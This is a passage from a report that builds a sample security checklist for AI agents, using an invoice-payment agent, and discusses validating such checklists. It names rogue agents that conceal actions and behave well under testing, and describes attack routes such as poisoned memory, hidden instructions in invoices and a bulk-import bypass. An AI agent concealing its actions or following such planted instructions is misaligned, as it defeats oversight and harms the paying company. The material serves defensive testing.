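No government document on agents is a checklist with tests and pass marks, but the official advice, attack experiments and incident reports contain most of the material for one. The 22 items below are an unofficial sample checklist built from that material and from practitioners' standards. No agency has reviewed it. Published guidance rarely gives numbers, so most of those in the sample, such as five minutes to shut an agent down, are choices that a company could reasonably change.

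### What every item needs

A checklist item should start with a single claim that is either true or false. The Secure Controls Framework's *Tool & API Invocation Controls*, one of 1,534 controls in a general catalogue, covers authenticating, authorising, validating and monitoring every tool call an agent makes. If a company does everything except the monitoring, neither "yes" nor "no" is correct, so a checklist should split this control into four items.

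Each item also needs a condition for when it applies. An agent that remembers nothing between sessions does not need a memory test, so the assessor should record "not applicable" and the reason, not a pass. Each item lists the layer it protects, so that a company can notice when most of its safeguards are in one layer. It also lists an owner, who must have the authority to fix a failure.

The assessment procedure lists the steps the assessor should take, and the audit evidence is what other people can inspect afterwards. A log of a refused request is better evidence than a screenshot of the setting meant to refuse it. The company should choose the pass threshold, and what it will do if the agent fails, before the test. Otherwise it may accept whatever result it gets, especially if the agent is already in use. The last two fields are a source, which lets readers compare the item with the original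 advice, and a review date, after which nobody should rely on the item until someone has checked it again.

Most official recommendations need rewriting to fit this form. For example, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that agents never carry out "high impact actions or outputs" without prior human approval. Two assessors could disagree about which actions those are, what the person has to see, and whether last month's approval still counts. OWASP, an open community that publishes security standards, has more precise wording. *C9 Autonomous Orchestration & Agentic Action Security*, a chapter that it drafted in April 2026, requires approval requests to show the complete details of an action, such as the recipient and amount. Each approval then works once, for exactly those details, and only for a limited time. A company still has to list the actions and choose the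 time limit. For payments, the result might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The accounting system refuses to send a payment that an agent has prepared unless a person has approved that exact amount and account within the past 24 hours. |
| Condition | The agent can prepare payments. |
| Layer | Human approval |
| Owner | Head of finance |
| Audit evidence | The approval rule as configured, and the accounting system's log of the test |
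| Assessment procedure | In a test copy, try to send six payments: one without approval, one with an expired approval, one with a used approval, one whose amount changed after approval, one whose account changed after approval, and one that is valid. |
| Pass threshold | Only the valid payment goes through. |
| Action on failure | Withdraw the agent's right to prepare payments until the system passes a new test. |
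| Source | Australian Signals Directorate, *C9* draft |
| Review date | 1 June 2027 |

The valid payment is there because a broken connection would also stop the other five.

### Design

The tables leave out three fields that are the same for nearly every item. Each item applies to any agent that can change something outside itself, unless the claim begins with "if". The evidence is a dated record of the test, with the settings or documents the assessor used. The review date is 1 June 2027, except for the incident item, which needs review by 1 March because NIST plans to update its incident response guide. Assessors should use a test copy of the company's systems wherever a test could do damage.

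A "protected field" is a value that could send money or data to the wrong place, such as a supplier's account number. The memory item comes from *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), which lists poisoned memory among the ten main risks of agents.

| Item and layer | Claim | Test and pass threshold | Owner, and action on failure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
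| 1. Task limits (instructions) | The agent's instructions match a signed statement of what it may and must not do. | Two reviewers compare the statement, the instructions and the list of tools. Pass: no mismatch. | Business owner. Correct the instructions before the next run. | NIST, NSA and CISA |
| 2. Budgets (harness) | The harness stops any run that exceeds its limit on time, tool calls or spending. | Start an endless task once for each limit. Pass: every run stops at its limit. | Engineering lead. Suspend unattended runs. | *C9* draft |
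| 3. Data trust (data tracking) | Material from outside the company cannot set a protected field. | Put a false value in 20 documents of different kinds. Pass: no accepted tool call contains it. | Engineering lead. Have staff enter the field. | Australian Signals Directorate |
| 4. Memory (data tracking) | If the agent keeps notes between sessions, a false note cannot set a protected field. | Plant five false notes and start a new session after each. Pass: no accepted tool call uses them. | Engineering lead. Clear the memory and switch it off. | Sotiropoulos and colleagues |
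| 5. Permissions (access) | The agent's account has no permission beyond its approved list. | Export and compare the permissions, then attempt one forbidden action in each system. Pass: nothing extra, and every attempt fails. | Owner of each system. Remove the permission the same day. | NIST, NSA and CISA |
| 6. Enforcement point (policy) | Software outside the model refuses forbidden requests by every route into a system. | Send a forbidden request by each route, then repeat with the policy service switched off. Pass: every request fails. | Security architect. Keep the agent offline until the route is closed. | *C9* draft |
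| 7. Isolation (sandbox) | Software in the agent's sandbox can reach only listed addresses. | Try ten unlisted addresses and one listed address. Pass: only the listed one answers. | Infrastructure lead. Cut the sandbox's network access. | NIST, NSA and CISA |
| 8. Irreversible actions (human approval) | Connected systems refuse an irreversible action unless a person has approved its exact details. | Adapt the six payment requests above. Pass: only the valid request succeeds. | Head of department. Withdraw the agent's right to request the action. | Australian Signals Directorate, *C9* draft |

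Whether the agent passes the data trust item depends only on which tool calls other systems accept, not on what the model writes. The model could repeat a thief's account number in its notes and the agent would still pass, as long as no payment could use that number.

### Deployment

Sources differ most on how long credentials should last. The joint guide from the Australian Signals Directorate recommends credentials that expire when the job is complete. An identity checklist from the Cloud Security Alliance suggests rotating an agent's credentials automatically, for example every 90 days, which could give a thief three months to use a stolen key. The two are compatible if the software that hosts the agent protects a key that changes every 90 days and uses it to obtain ten-minute tokens. The item below tests the tokens because the agent presents them to other systems.

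The three-month limit between attack tests comes from AIUC-1, a certification standard for agents. According to the copy at myctrl.tools, qualified third parties must test an agent's tool calls at least once a quarter. The shutdown limit is based on guidance from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, which says revoking an agent's identity should cut off unauthorised access within minutes.

| Item and layer | Claim | Test and pass threshold | Owner, and action on failure | Source |
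|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9. Registry (identity) | Connected systems accept only agents that the registry lists under a named owner. | Compare the registry with the agents running, and present an unregistered key to each system. Pass: no unlisted agent, and no system accepts the key. | Security manager. Stop the unlisted agents. | Australian Signals Directorate |
| 10. Credentials (identity) | The agent's access tokens stop working after ten minutes. | Copy a token for each system and use it again after 11 minutes. Pass: every system refuses. | Identity manager. Revoke the tokens and shorten their lifetime. | Australian Signals Directorate |
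| 11. Secrets (identity) | The model never receives a password, key or token. | Store a dummy key with the real ones, run 50 tasks, and search everything the model received. Pass: no sign of the key. | Engineering lead. Replace every exposed key. | *C9* draft |
| 12. Approved tools (supply chain) | The harness loads only listed tools in listed versions. | Offer an altered copy of a listed tool, and a new tool with a similar name. Pass: neither loads. | Engineering lead. Disable outside tools. | Australian Signals Directorate, *C9* draft |
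| 13. Staged autonomy (whole system) | The agent has no more autonomy than its owner last approved. | Compare the settings with the signed approval and the results that justified it. Pass: no difference, and results that met the written conditions. | Business owner. Return to the previous stage. | Australian Signals Directorate |
| 14. Attack tests (whole system) | The complete agent has passed an attack test within three months and since its last significant change. | Testers run 300 attacks, including new ones written for this agent. Pass: no forbidden action succeeds. | Security manager. Return to the previous stage of autonomy. | NIST, NSA and CISA, myctrl.tools |
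| 15. Shutdown (response) | Staff can end the agent's access to every system within five minutes. | Start a harmless task and order a shutdown without warning, once in office hours and once outside them. Pass: no system accepts a request after five minutes. | Security manager. Run the agent only when someone can stop it. | NIST, NSA and CISA, AWS |
| 16. Rollback (recovery) | Staff can restore a day's changes within four hours. | Let the agent alter 50 test records, restore them and compare. Pass: all 50 match. | Owner of each system. Lower the number of changes that the agent may make in a day. | *C9* draft |

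Staff also need to know when to order a real shutdown. Saul (2026), who manages AWS's customer incident response team, advised companies to prepare a decision tree for containment that shows what they can isolate without breaking production and what harm doing nothing would cause. For the invoice agent, the tree would be short. Stopping it leaves the finance staff with about 20 invoices a day to process by hand, which is inconvenient but much cheaper than paying a thief, so whoever is on duty should be able to stop it without a manager's permission.

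### Audit

In the audit items, "replaying" a decision means reconstructing it from records, because the agent may act differently if someone runs it again on the same email. The log therefore has to contain enough detail about the original run to do this. OWASP's *Input threats* recommends recording the model's version and output. A control framework that LatticeFlow hosts adds the inputs, the time, the user, the session and the tool calls.

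An agent's permissions are worth checking again after launch, even if it passed the first check. At the lowest of AWS's maturity levels for agent identity, agents share long-lived keys that nobody can revoke. At the next level, each agent has its own role and separate logs, but its permissions still commonly drift from what the company intended.

| Item and layer | Claim | Test and pass threshold | Owner, and action on failure | Source |
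|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17. Log completeness (logging) | The log accounts for every change that the agent made. | Pick 60 changes at random from the connected systems. Pass: the log shows the requester, authorisation, tool inputs and outcome for all 60. | Security manager. Close the gap and take a new sample. | *C9* draft |
| 18. Permission drift (access) | Every change to the agent's permissions since the last audit has a recorded approval. | Compare the current permissions with the last audit's. Pass: no unexplained difference. | Owner of each system. Restore the earlier permissions. | Australian Signals Directorate, AWS |
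| 19. Replaying a decision (logging) | Someone who did not build the agent can explain its actions from the records. | An assessor reconstructs ten random actions, including the input, model version, rule and approver. Pass: all ten, within 30 minutes each. | Engineering lead. Add the missing details to the log. | OWASP, LatticeFlow |
| 20. Approval quality (human approval) | Reviewers reject at least 90% of false requests. | Add 20 false requests to the queue during the audit period. Pass: reviewers reject at least 18. | Head of department. Lower the agent's limits, change the review and repeat the test. | IMDA |
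| 21. Incidents (whole system) | The incident register contains every incident and near-miss since the last audit, with a severity score. | Pick 20 alerts and blocked requests from the logs. Pass: the register contains each one or a reason for excluding it. | Security manager. Investigate the missing cases. | NIST, NSA and CISA |
| 22. Changes (whole system) | No model, tool, instruction or policy has changed since its last test. | Compare the current versions with those in the test records. Pass: no difference. | Engineering lead. Repeat the tests or restore the old version. | OWASP |

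If all 60 changes in the sample appear in the log, the company can be 95% confident that the log is missing fewer than about 5% of all changes. This check can reveal large gaps in the log, but it would probably not catch an attacker who erased one entry.

### The invoice agent's settings

The company with the invoice agent has to turn these items into settings. As before, the agent handles 400 invoices a month and refers 5% of them to a finance employee.

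| Subject | Setting |
|---|---|
| Payment limit | £5,000 for one supplier in any seven days, and £40,000 a day for all suppliers |
| Budget for each invoice | Five minutes, 30 tool calls and £1 of model use |
| Protected field | The supplier's account number, which only the contract database can supply |
| Memory | The layout of each supplier's invoices, and nothing about payments |
| Network | The email server, contract database, accounting system, model provider and currency converter |
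| Access tokens | Ten minutes, for one operation and one supplier |
| Approval | One named employee for each payment, valid for 24 hours |
| First stage of autonomy | The agent drafts payments for three months, and staff enter them by hand |

The seven-day limit on each supplier stops the agent from splitting a large invoice to avoid a manager's signature, but not an attack that spreads small payments over many suppliers. If the agent could prepare 40 payments a day, about twice its normal workload, the supplier limit alone would allow £200,000 in one day, so the company also needs the limit on the daily total. Both limits will sometimes delay legitimate invoices, and staff can then prepare those payments.

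Suppose the company assesses the 16 design and deployment items before launch and the six audit items a year later, and the agent passes 20 of the 22.

The first failure is at the enforcement point. The assessor finds four routes for changing a supplier's bank details and tries a forbidden change through each. The accounting system blocks three, but the fourth, a bulk import function that updates supplier records from a spreadsheet, lets the change through. The agent is allowed to upload files because it has to attach invoices to payments, and the import function processes any uploaded spreadsheet under its own administrator account.

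The agent had passed the permissions item a day earlier. Its account had exactly the permissions on the approved list, and the assessor's attempt to edit a supplier directly had failed. The fault was in how another program handled a harmless permission. Retraining the model or filtering its email would have left that route open.

The company keeps the agent offline, as the item requires. It restricts the agent's uploads to attachments on existing payments and changes the import function to run only after a finance employee logs in and confirms the list of changes. The assessor then repeats the test on all four routes, because a repair to one can affect another. Every request fails.

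The second failure appears in the audit. During the year, the company added 20 false invoices to the 240 referrals, and the employee rejected only 13. Most of the seven that the employee approved charged for more hours than the company had ordered. The screen showed the agent's explanation for the extra hours at the top, but the contract was on a separate tab, which the employee usually had not opened.

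The company lowers the agent's limit to £1,000 per supplier while it fixes the review. The new screen shows the contract and order figures beside the invoice figures, and hides the agent's explanation until the employee decides. In a new three-month test, the employee rejects 19 of 20 false invoices.

This repair is less certain than the first. The 20 false invoices made up a quarter of that period's queue, so the employee may have guessed that a test was under way. The sample is also so small that a reviewer who catches 80% of false invoices would reach a threshold of 18 out of 20 about one time in five. The company should keep adding a few false invoices and look at the results over a longer period.

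### A small firm that buys a finished agent

A firm with 12 employees and 40 invoices a month might buy the same kind of agent as a finished product. It can still test whatever happens in its own accounting system, including the agent's permissions, the approval rule, the routes to bank details and the shutdown. Its registry might be one line in a spreadsheet.

The firm cannot easily inspect the harness, so it has to rely on the supplier for budgets, memory, secrets, approved tools and isolation. The firm checks the same claims, but its evidence is now a test report that names the agent, the model version and the tools tested. A report on "our AI platform" may describe a product that the firm does not use. OWASP suggests that buyers refer to specific requirements in its AI Security Verification Standard (AISVS) when they evaluate suppliers. The draft chapter on agents became part of that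 standard.

A certificate can replace some of these reports. BSI, which audits companies' operational controls for AIUC-1, says the certification combines attack tests with a structured audit. The firm should still check which version the certificate covers and test its own settings, because a certified agent can still pay a thief if the customer has given it administrator rights.

The change item becomes a contract term requiring the supplier to give notice before it replaces the model. After each change, the firm could send the agent 20 invoices with hidden instructions. Even if every attack failed, the true success rate could still be as high as 14%, so this test would only catch an agent that had become much worse at resisting them. The accounting system's fixed limits matter even more for such a firm than for the larger company.

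One person will probably be responsible for most of the items, so someone else should assess them. The firm's outside accountant could attempt the forbidden changes and review the approvals.

### A company with several agents

Splitting the invoice agent into four creates more to test. Each agent needs its own line in the registry, its own credentials and its own memory. The *C9* draft also proposes limits on the group. For example, if the company allows 30 tool calls for each invoice, the harness should count them across the chain. Otherwise each of the four agents could make 30 calls, for a total of 120.

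The permissions item has to cover requests between agents. When an agent acts for a person or another system, the draft would allow an action only if both the agent and that person or system have permission for it. An assessor could have the email agent ask the payment agent for a payment without involving the agent that checks contracts. The payment agent should be unable to carry out that request. NIST, NSA and CISA likewise recommend limiting communication between agents to the intended channels.

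The attack test should give the hostile text to the first agent and look for harm at the last. Testing the four agents separately would miss an instruction that the email agent ignores but copies into its summary. The company also needs to check the values that agents pass on, since a correctly formatted message can still contain an absurd amount.

The shutdown test changes most. Staff have to stop all four agents and prevent the harness from starting new ones. If they stop only the payment agent, the email agent might keep refilling the payment queue, and payments would resume as soon as somebody restarted the payment agent.

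### How the items scale with risk

AISVS divides its requirements into three levels. The first is for every AI system, including internal tools. The second is for systems that handle sensitive data or make consequential decisions, and the third is for high-assurance settings such as critical infrastructure. OWASP says most production systems should aim for at least the second level, and the invoice agent would be one of them.

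A level can omit a control that a particular agent needs. The *C9* draft puts the basic approval rule at the first level, expiring approvals at the second and tested rollback at the third. An invoice agent at the second level would therefore not need a rollback drill, although it can alter hundreds of payment records in a month. A company would do better to choose controls based on what the agent can damage and how easily staff can reverse the damage, and to treat the level as a minimum.

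An agent that arranges internal meetings might need only the items on task limits, permissions, the registry, credentials, shutdown and changes. An agent that can release payments by itself would need all 22 items, with stricter thresholds. For example, the company could run 3,000 attacks instead of 300 and hire an independent assessor.

Companies should avoid combining the results into a score. The invoice agent passed 15 of the 16 items that the company assessed before launch, or 94%, but an attacker could still have changed any supplier's bank details. Some failures should keep an agent offline whatever its other results. For the invoice agent, these are failures in permissions, the enforcement point, irreversible actions and shutdown.

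### What a machine can check

Software can check 11 of the items with little human help: budgets, permissions, isolation, irreversible actions, the registry, credentials, secrets, approved tools, log completeness, permission drift and changes. A company could run most of these checks every night, so an auditor could review a year of results instead of one day's.

Six other checklist items need people to prepare or supervise them. A program can send a forbidden request by every route on a list, but someone has to know to include the bulk import function. A program can also run attacks, but the most useful ones come from people who have studied the agent. The data trust, memory, shutdown and rollback items need people to choose realistic cases or take part in a drill.

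The other five (task limits, staged autonomy, replaying a decision, approval quality and incidents) depend mainly on judgement. Software can count how many false invoices an employee rejected, but a person has to judge whether the invoices were realistic and whether three months without an incident justify a higher payment limit.

Automated checks can also test the wrong thing. Microsoft's *NIST RFI* (2026) is a self-assessment of its Agent Governance Toolkit against NIST's questions about agent security. A program searched the toolkit's files for words such as "sandbox", "audit" and "identity" and graded the support for each of 25 questions. It recorded 8 as yes, 15 as partial and 2 as gaps. Microsoft states that the scan does not validate how the software behaves when it runs, and advises reviewers to attach real logs. The scan provides a useful index to the toolkit's features, but a customer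 could install the toolkit, leave the sandbox switched off and receive the same grades. The isolation item avoids this problem because its test tries to connect from inside the running agent.

### Existing practitioner lists

OWASP's agentic top ten is the best-known list of agent risks for practitioners. Hundreds of experts contributed to it, and a NIST researcher was among the reviewers. The list includes a named incident for each of six of the ten risks. A company can use it to find threats missing from its own checklist.

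| Risk in OWASP's list | Named incident | Items in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Goal hijacking | EchoLeak | Data trust, attack tests |
| Tool misuse | Amazon Q | Task limits, enforcement point, irreversible actions |
| Identity and privilege abuse | None | Permissions, credentials, secrets |
| Supply chain weaknesses | GitHub MCP exploit | Approved tools |
| Unexpected code execution | AutoGPT | Isolation |
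| Poisoned memory and context | Gemini memory attack | Memory |
| Insecure communication between agents | None | None for a single agent |
| Cascading failures | None | Budgets and shutdown, in part |
| Exploitation of human trust | None | Approval quality |
| Rogue agents | Replit | Isolation and shutdown, in part |

The sample checklist is weakest against rogue agents, which conceal their actions or pursue their own aims. It can limit and stop such an agent, but none of the 22 items would reveal one that behaved well in every test. The top ten lists risks but gives auditors no method for deciding whether a particular agent has dealt with them.

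In September, OWASP (2026) released a new top ten of risks for applications built on language models, and for the first time weighed experts' rankings against thousands of real incidents. "Excessive agency", which broadly means giving an AI system more power than it needs, came third. Michael Bargury, an executive at the security company Zenity, said the experts' rankings and the incident data matched most clearly on this risk. That supports the sample's emphasis on permissions and enforcement, though Zenity sells agent security and the project's sponsors have similar interests. OWASP has also been given an Agent Control Standard, which concerns enforcement while an agent runs and may eventually provide better wording for the enforcement item.

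More than 30 chief information security officers met weekly in early 2026 to work on governing agents (Damore, 2026, *CISOs Build Practical Playbook for Governing Agentic AI*). CyberRisk Alliance's *Agentic AI Executive Reporting Toolkit* (July 2026) presents the results as a 90-day plan, eight questions for executives and five principles. One principle is to treat agents as identities, each with an owner, permissions and logs.

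The toolkit covers management work that the sample omits, such as writing an acceptable use policy, training staff and deciding which projects to fund. It covers verification in much less detail. One of its questions is how a company knows that its agents behave as intended, but the public version has no tests or pass marks for answering it. The templates that might help, including a matrix for human approval and a framework for kill switches, are available only to subscribers.

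Its schedule is also risky if companies follow the steps in order. In the last 30 days, they would approve the first production uses before connecting the monitoring and holding a tabletop exercise, in which staff talk through an imagined incident. The sample requires shutdown and rollback drills before launch. A company could keep the 90-day plan but do the monitoring and exercise steps before that approval.

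AISVS is much closer to the sample, and more thorough. Version 1.0 has 191 requirements in 12 chapters. A company buying an invoice agent would leave several of these, on training data and models, to its supplier. A companion wiki gives audit steps and evidence for each requirement. Beard argues in *OWASP AISVS 1.0* that companies need this kind of evidence because governance documents alone do not prove that controls work. Beard is a consultant at LRQA, which sells such assessments, but the point is sound.

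Even AISVS leaves some of the most important numbers to its users. Requirement v1.0-C9.4.3 reads "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule." It sets no maximum interval, so a company that replaced its agent's keys every five years would comply. OWASP has good reason not to set one interval for every AI system, but a company that puts the requirement in a contract should specify one. It should also cite the version, as OWASP recommends, because the identifiers can change.

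## How a checklist could be validated and kept current

Nobody has tested whether agents that pass the sample checklist come to less harm than agents that fail it. Surgeons have used and studied checklists for much longer, and the same kind of list can appear to save many lives in one study and hardly any in another.

### The surgical checklist

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team confirms aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared outcomes before and after eight hospitals in eight countries adopted it. The results led hospitals around the world to adopt the checklist too. Ontario's government made its hospitals report publicly how often they used a checklist. *Introduction of Surgical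 Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) then made a similar comparison across the province.

| | Eight hospitals | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | Each hospital had a local leader, training and feedback on its weaknesses | 101 hospitals, with no required team training |
| Patients or operations | 3,733 before, 3,955 after | 109,341 before, 106,370 after |
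| Source of data | Trained collectors who followed each patient | Administrative health records |
| Deaths | 1.5% before, 0.8% after | 0.71% before, 0.65% after |
| Complications | 11.0% before, 7.0% after | 3.86% before, 3.82% after |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. The study was large enough to rule out a halving of deaths there, but not a reduction of about a fifth or less.

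The two studies conflict less on deaths than the table suggests. In the four high-income hospitals that Haynes and colleagues studied, one of them in Toronto, deaths fell only from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could have been chance. Ontario's patients also had less to gain, since 61% of their operations were outpatient procedures. The difference in complications is harder to explain. Complications fell from 10.3% to 7.1% in the high-income hospitals but barely changed in Ontario, although administrative records may have missed some changes.

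Ontario's hospitals reported using the surgical checklist in at least 98% of operations after June 2010, but Urbach and colleagues suggest that staff may not have followed it properly. In The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*, Lucian Leape, a patient safety researcher at Harvard, also doubts such figures. Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025) support these doubts in *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*. They watched video of 45 operations at a Copenhagen hospital and counted an item as done only if somebody spoke it aloud at the right time. By that measure, staff had done 47% of the items, while the medical records showed 89%.

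Staff in the original eight hospitals may also have worked more carefully because they knew researchers were studying them (the Hawthorne effect). The checklist's individual steps do not easily explain one hospital's results. In 94% of operations there, staff already took all six safety measures that the researchers tracked, and that share did not change. Complications still fell from 11.6% to 7.0%, perhaps because of better teamwork or the Hawthorne effect.

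Advocates of the checklist objected to the Ontario study's method in a reply that Longwoods published, and worried that the study would harm patients. One of them had helped to introduce the checklist across Canada, and so had a stake in the answer. The study's more basic weakness is that it had no comparison group, and neither did the study they preferred.

Later research supplied some comparisons. *Developing a framework for the ethical design and conduct of pragmatic trials* describes a Norwegian trial in which surgical units at two hospitals switched to the checklist in random order. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* reports that surgical deaths in Scotland fell by 36.6% in relative terms alongside a national programme, with no such trend among other patients. But *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies,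 found mixed results, and the Norwegian trial excluded operations in which staff did not comply. On balance, the surgical checklist probably helps when teams actually use it, but a high reported rate of use is poor evidence that they do.

### Cyber Essentials and federal paperwork

Cyber Essentials is a UK government certification scheme with five groups of basic controls, covering firewalls, configuration, access, malware and software updates. *Basic Cyber Hygiene* (Such, Ciholas and colleagues) assessed how 200 randomly chosen known vulnerabilities would affect four small and medium-sized companies. Of the 137 that applied to at least one company, the controls would protect fully against 95 (69%) and partly against 40 (29%). In 38 of those 40 cases, the company would have to wait for a supplier to release a patch.

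The researchers reviewed network designs and settings and interviewed staff, but did not carry out any attacks. They assumed that the companies applied the controls almost perfectly, and they left out phishing, insiders and targeted attacks. The *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), cites an earlier report by the same researchers as showing that the controls mitigate 99% of internet vulnerabilities. That figure seems to include vulnerabilities that the controls only partly mitigate.

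The evaluation surveyed 606 current and former users of the scheme and 516 organisations that had never held a certificate. About 91% of users said the scheme had improved their confidence in being protected. The uncertified organisations were similarly confident, so the evaluators suspected overconfidence. They did not try to measure successful attacks, because attacks are infrequent and victims may not disclose them.

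Insurance data are more informative. DSIT cites a finding that certified organisations made 80% fewer claims than others with the same policy. In *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a government minister gave a figure of 92% and said the government could now "prove" that the scheme improves security. The figures are encouraging but do not prove this, because organisations that seek a certificate may already be more careful.

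In the United States, the Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002 made agencies document the security of their systems, and critics complained that it rewarded paperwork. John Streufert, then the State Department's chief information security officer, told Congress in 2010 that the department had spent $133 million over six years on about 95,000 pages of documentation. The department had also started scanning its computers every few days and grading each office on the results, and its measured risk fell by about 90% in a year. The true improvement was probably smaller, because the grades covered only weaknesses that a scanner could find. But an office could raise its grade only by changing its computers.

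### When the hazard adapts

Unlike the infections that a hospital checklist is meant to prevent, attackers can read a public security checklist and concentrate on whatever it omits, so a benefit that researchers measure this year may shrink by next year. Attackers can also switch from certified companies to easier targets. Early adopters would then make fewer insurance claims partly because other companies suffered more attacks, and requiring every company to adopt the checklist would achieve less than the early adopters' results suggested.

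The lessons about implementation apply to agent checklists better than the numbers do. An auditor should test the invoice agent because the records may be wrong, which is also why the Copenhagen researchers watched the video. Staff also need training and time, or they will treat the checklist as a form to fill in. Items that set fixed limits on permissions should stay useful longer than items that rely on filters, which attackers can learn to evade.

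Tests of an agent checklist could check whether it covers the known threats, whether auditors who use it reach the same conclusions, whether systems that score better on it have fewer successful attacks, and whether companies that adopt it suffer less harm.

### Coverage of known threats

In *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) applied the coverage test to 16 existing frameworks, scoring each on a three-point scale against 193 threats to multi-agent systems. OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative scored highest, at 65.3%. The frameworks scored lowest on data leakage and on non-determinism, where an agent may respond differently to the same input. Five threats were not covered by any framework.

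The percentage may overstate how much the frameworks cover. If the scale runs from 1 to 3, as the reported averages suggest, and OWASP's 65.3% is a share of the maximum, a framework that covered nothing would still get 33%. OWASP's average would be 1.96, just under the 2 that Nguyen and colleagues set as the minimum they expected.

The threat list has weaknesses too. A generative AI model drafted about 1,700 candidate threats, and one certified professional did the first expert review. Some entries overlap. For example, two describe tools that run unseen when a user accepts a suggestion, so a framework could gain or lose credit twice for the same point. The list also deliberately leaves out threats that single agents already face, so a checklist could do well on it and still miss an invoice agent with administrator rights.

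Such a list is still a good source of questions. One of its threats concerns systems that automatically approve a request if nobody answers in time. An attacker could submit a payment on a Friday evening with a two-hour limit, and it would go through before anyone returned to work. The sample checklist's test of irreversible actions includes a payment without approval, but an assessor might record a pass as soon as they saw that payment waiting. The assessor should leave the request unanswered until the time limit has passed.

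Matching a checklist against a list of threats rewards vague wording, because an item such as "monitor the agent" relates to nearly every threat. In a stricter test, researchers would plant faults in a trial agent, such as a token that never expires or an import function that anyone can use. Auditors would then follow the checklist, and the researchers would count the faults the auditors found. Someone who did not help write the checklist should choose the faults, since its writers would tend to pick ones they had already thought of.

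### Agreement between auditors

NIST's SP 800-53A, the companion to its control catalogue, explains how to assess whether an organisation has a control and whether it works. It breaks each control into statements that an assessor marks "satisfied" or "other than satisfied", and it offers three methods:

- **Examine:** study documents, settings and records. For the invoice agent, the assessor could compare its permissions with the approved list.
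- **Interview:** question the people responsible. The assessor could ask the finance staff how they change a supplier's bank details.
- **Test:** make the system do something under known conditions and compare the result with what should happen. The assessor could attempt a forbidden change.

Assessors also choose how thoroughly to apply each method, from basic to comprehensive. The methods can produce different results for the same control. The invoice agent's permissions matched the approved list, so an assessor relying on examination alone would have passed it. An interview might have revealed the bulk import function if the assessor asked someone who used it. The test showed that the function allowed a forbidden change.

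Two auditors who use different methods may therefore disagree even when both are competent. To measure how often they do, researchers could have two auditors assess the same agents separately and calculate Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck. Suppose that the auditors answer 100 items, that each passes 50 and fails 50, and that they agree on 80. If they had answered at random in those proportions, they would have agreed on about 50. Kappa is then:

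κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.6

The auditors achieved 60% of the agreement possible beyond chance. This counts as moderate by a common rule of thumb, although the rule's labels are arbitrary.

Two auditors can reach the same 80% agreement without agreeing on a single failure. This happens if each auditor passes 90 of the 100 items, which raises chance agreement to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82, and lowers kappa to −0.11. Companies will mostly submit agents that they expect to pass, so the study should include agents with known faults and report separately how often the auditors agree on failures.

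One agent and 22 items would be too small a sample to measure how well two auditors agree. With an estimated kappa of 0.6, the true value could plausibly lie between about 0.3 and 0.9. Ten agents would give 220 pairs of answers and narrow the range to roughly 0.5 to 0.7, or somewhat wider because answers about the same agent are related. The researchers should also look at agreement on each item, so that the checklist's authors can rewrite any item that auditors keep interpreting differently. High agreement would not show that the checklist works, because two auditors who read the same inaccurate record would both give the wrong answer.

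### Results and successful attacks

Researchers could assess a group of agents with the checklist, then have a separate team attack the same agents without seeing the checklist results. If the items matter, agents that passed more of them should resist more attacks. The total score is acceptable for this comparison, although a company shouldn't approve an agent based on it. The researchers would have to exclude the sample checklist's attack test from the total, or they would partly be using attack results to predict attack results.

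With 30 agents, the correlation between score and attack success would have to be stronger than about −0.36 to be unlikely to arise by chance. Even a strong correlation could mislead, because companies that limit permissions carefully may also choose more resistant models, and models differ greatly in how often attacks succeed. The researchers should therefore compare agents that run on the same model.

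Testers could learn more by switching off one control at a time, so that the agent fails a single checklist item. This would show which items do the most to stop attacks. Most published attack experiments lack this kind of layer-by-layer test.

### Harm to adopters

Companies ultimately want to lose less money and data, but it is much harder to measure whether the checklist achieves this. If 2% of companies with payment agents suffered a serious loss each year and the checklist halved that rate, researchers would need about 2,300 companies using the checklist and as many not using it for an 80% chance of detecting the difference within a year.

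Existing surveys could help validate a checklist. The UK government's *Cyber security longitudinal survey* (2026) follows the same medium and large organisations over several years, partly to link their security practices with later incidents. It could add questions about agents and checklists. The answers would need careful reading, because companies that adopt a checklist might report more harm than others simply because they have better logs and detect more of it. Insurance claims are less open to this problem, since a company usually notices when a large payment has gone missing.

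### A trial with 60 companies

A smaller trial is feasible if it measures the results of controlled attacks instead of real losses. Researchers could go through insurers to recruit 60 companies whose agents prepare payments. Half, chosen at random, would adopt the checklist immediately, with training and an outside assessor. The other half would keep their usual security for six months as a comparison group, then receive the checklist.

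At six months, attackers who did not know which group a company was in would spend five days on a test copy of each agent. They would succeed if the agent completed any action on a list of forbidden actions that the researchers had fixed in advance. If attackers succeeded against 70% of the comparison agents and 35% of the others, the trial would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a fall from 70% to 55% would take about 160 companies in each group. Testing 60 agents would take 300 days of skilled work, which a government or a group of insurers could afford.

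The main bias would come from companies dropping out, because those that found the checklist difficult would be the most likely to leave. The results from the remaining companies would then make the checklist look better than it was. The researchers should try to attack every agent, and count each company in its original group whether or not it finished the checklist. The Norwegian surgical trial was open to a similar bias because it excluded operations in which staff had not complied.

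Other problems would be smaller or easier to allow for. Companies in the comparison group might read the public checklist and adopt parts of it, which would make the effect look smaller. Companies that volunteered would probably be more careful than average. The Norwegian design, in which every unit switches in turn, would suit agents less well, since companies that switched later might do better only because newer models had come out. Attacking both groups in the same month avoids this.

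### When an assessment expires

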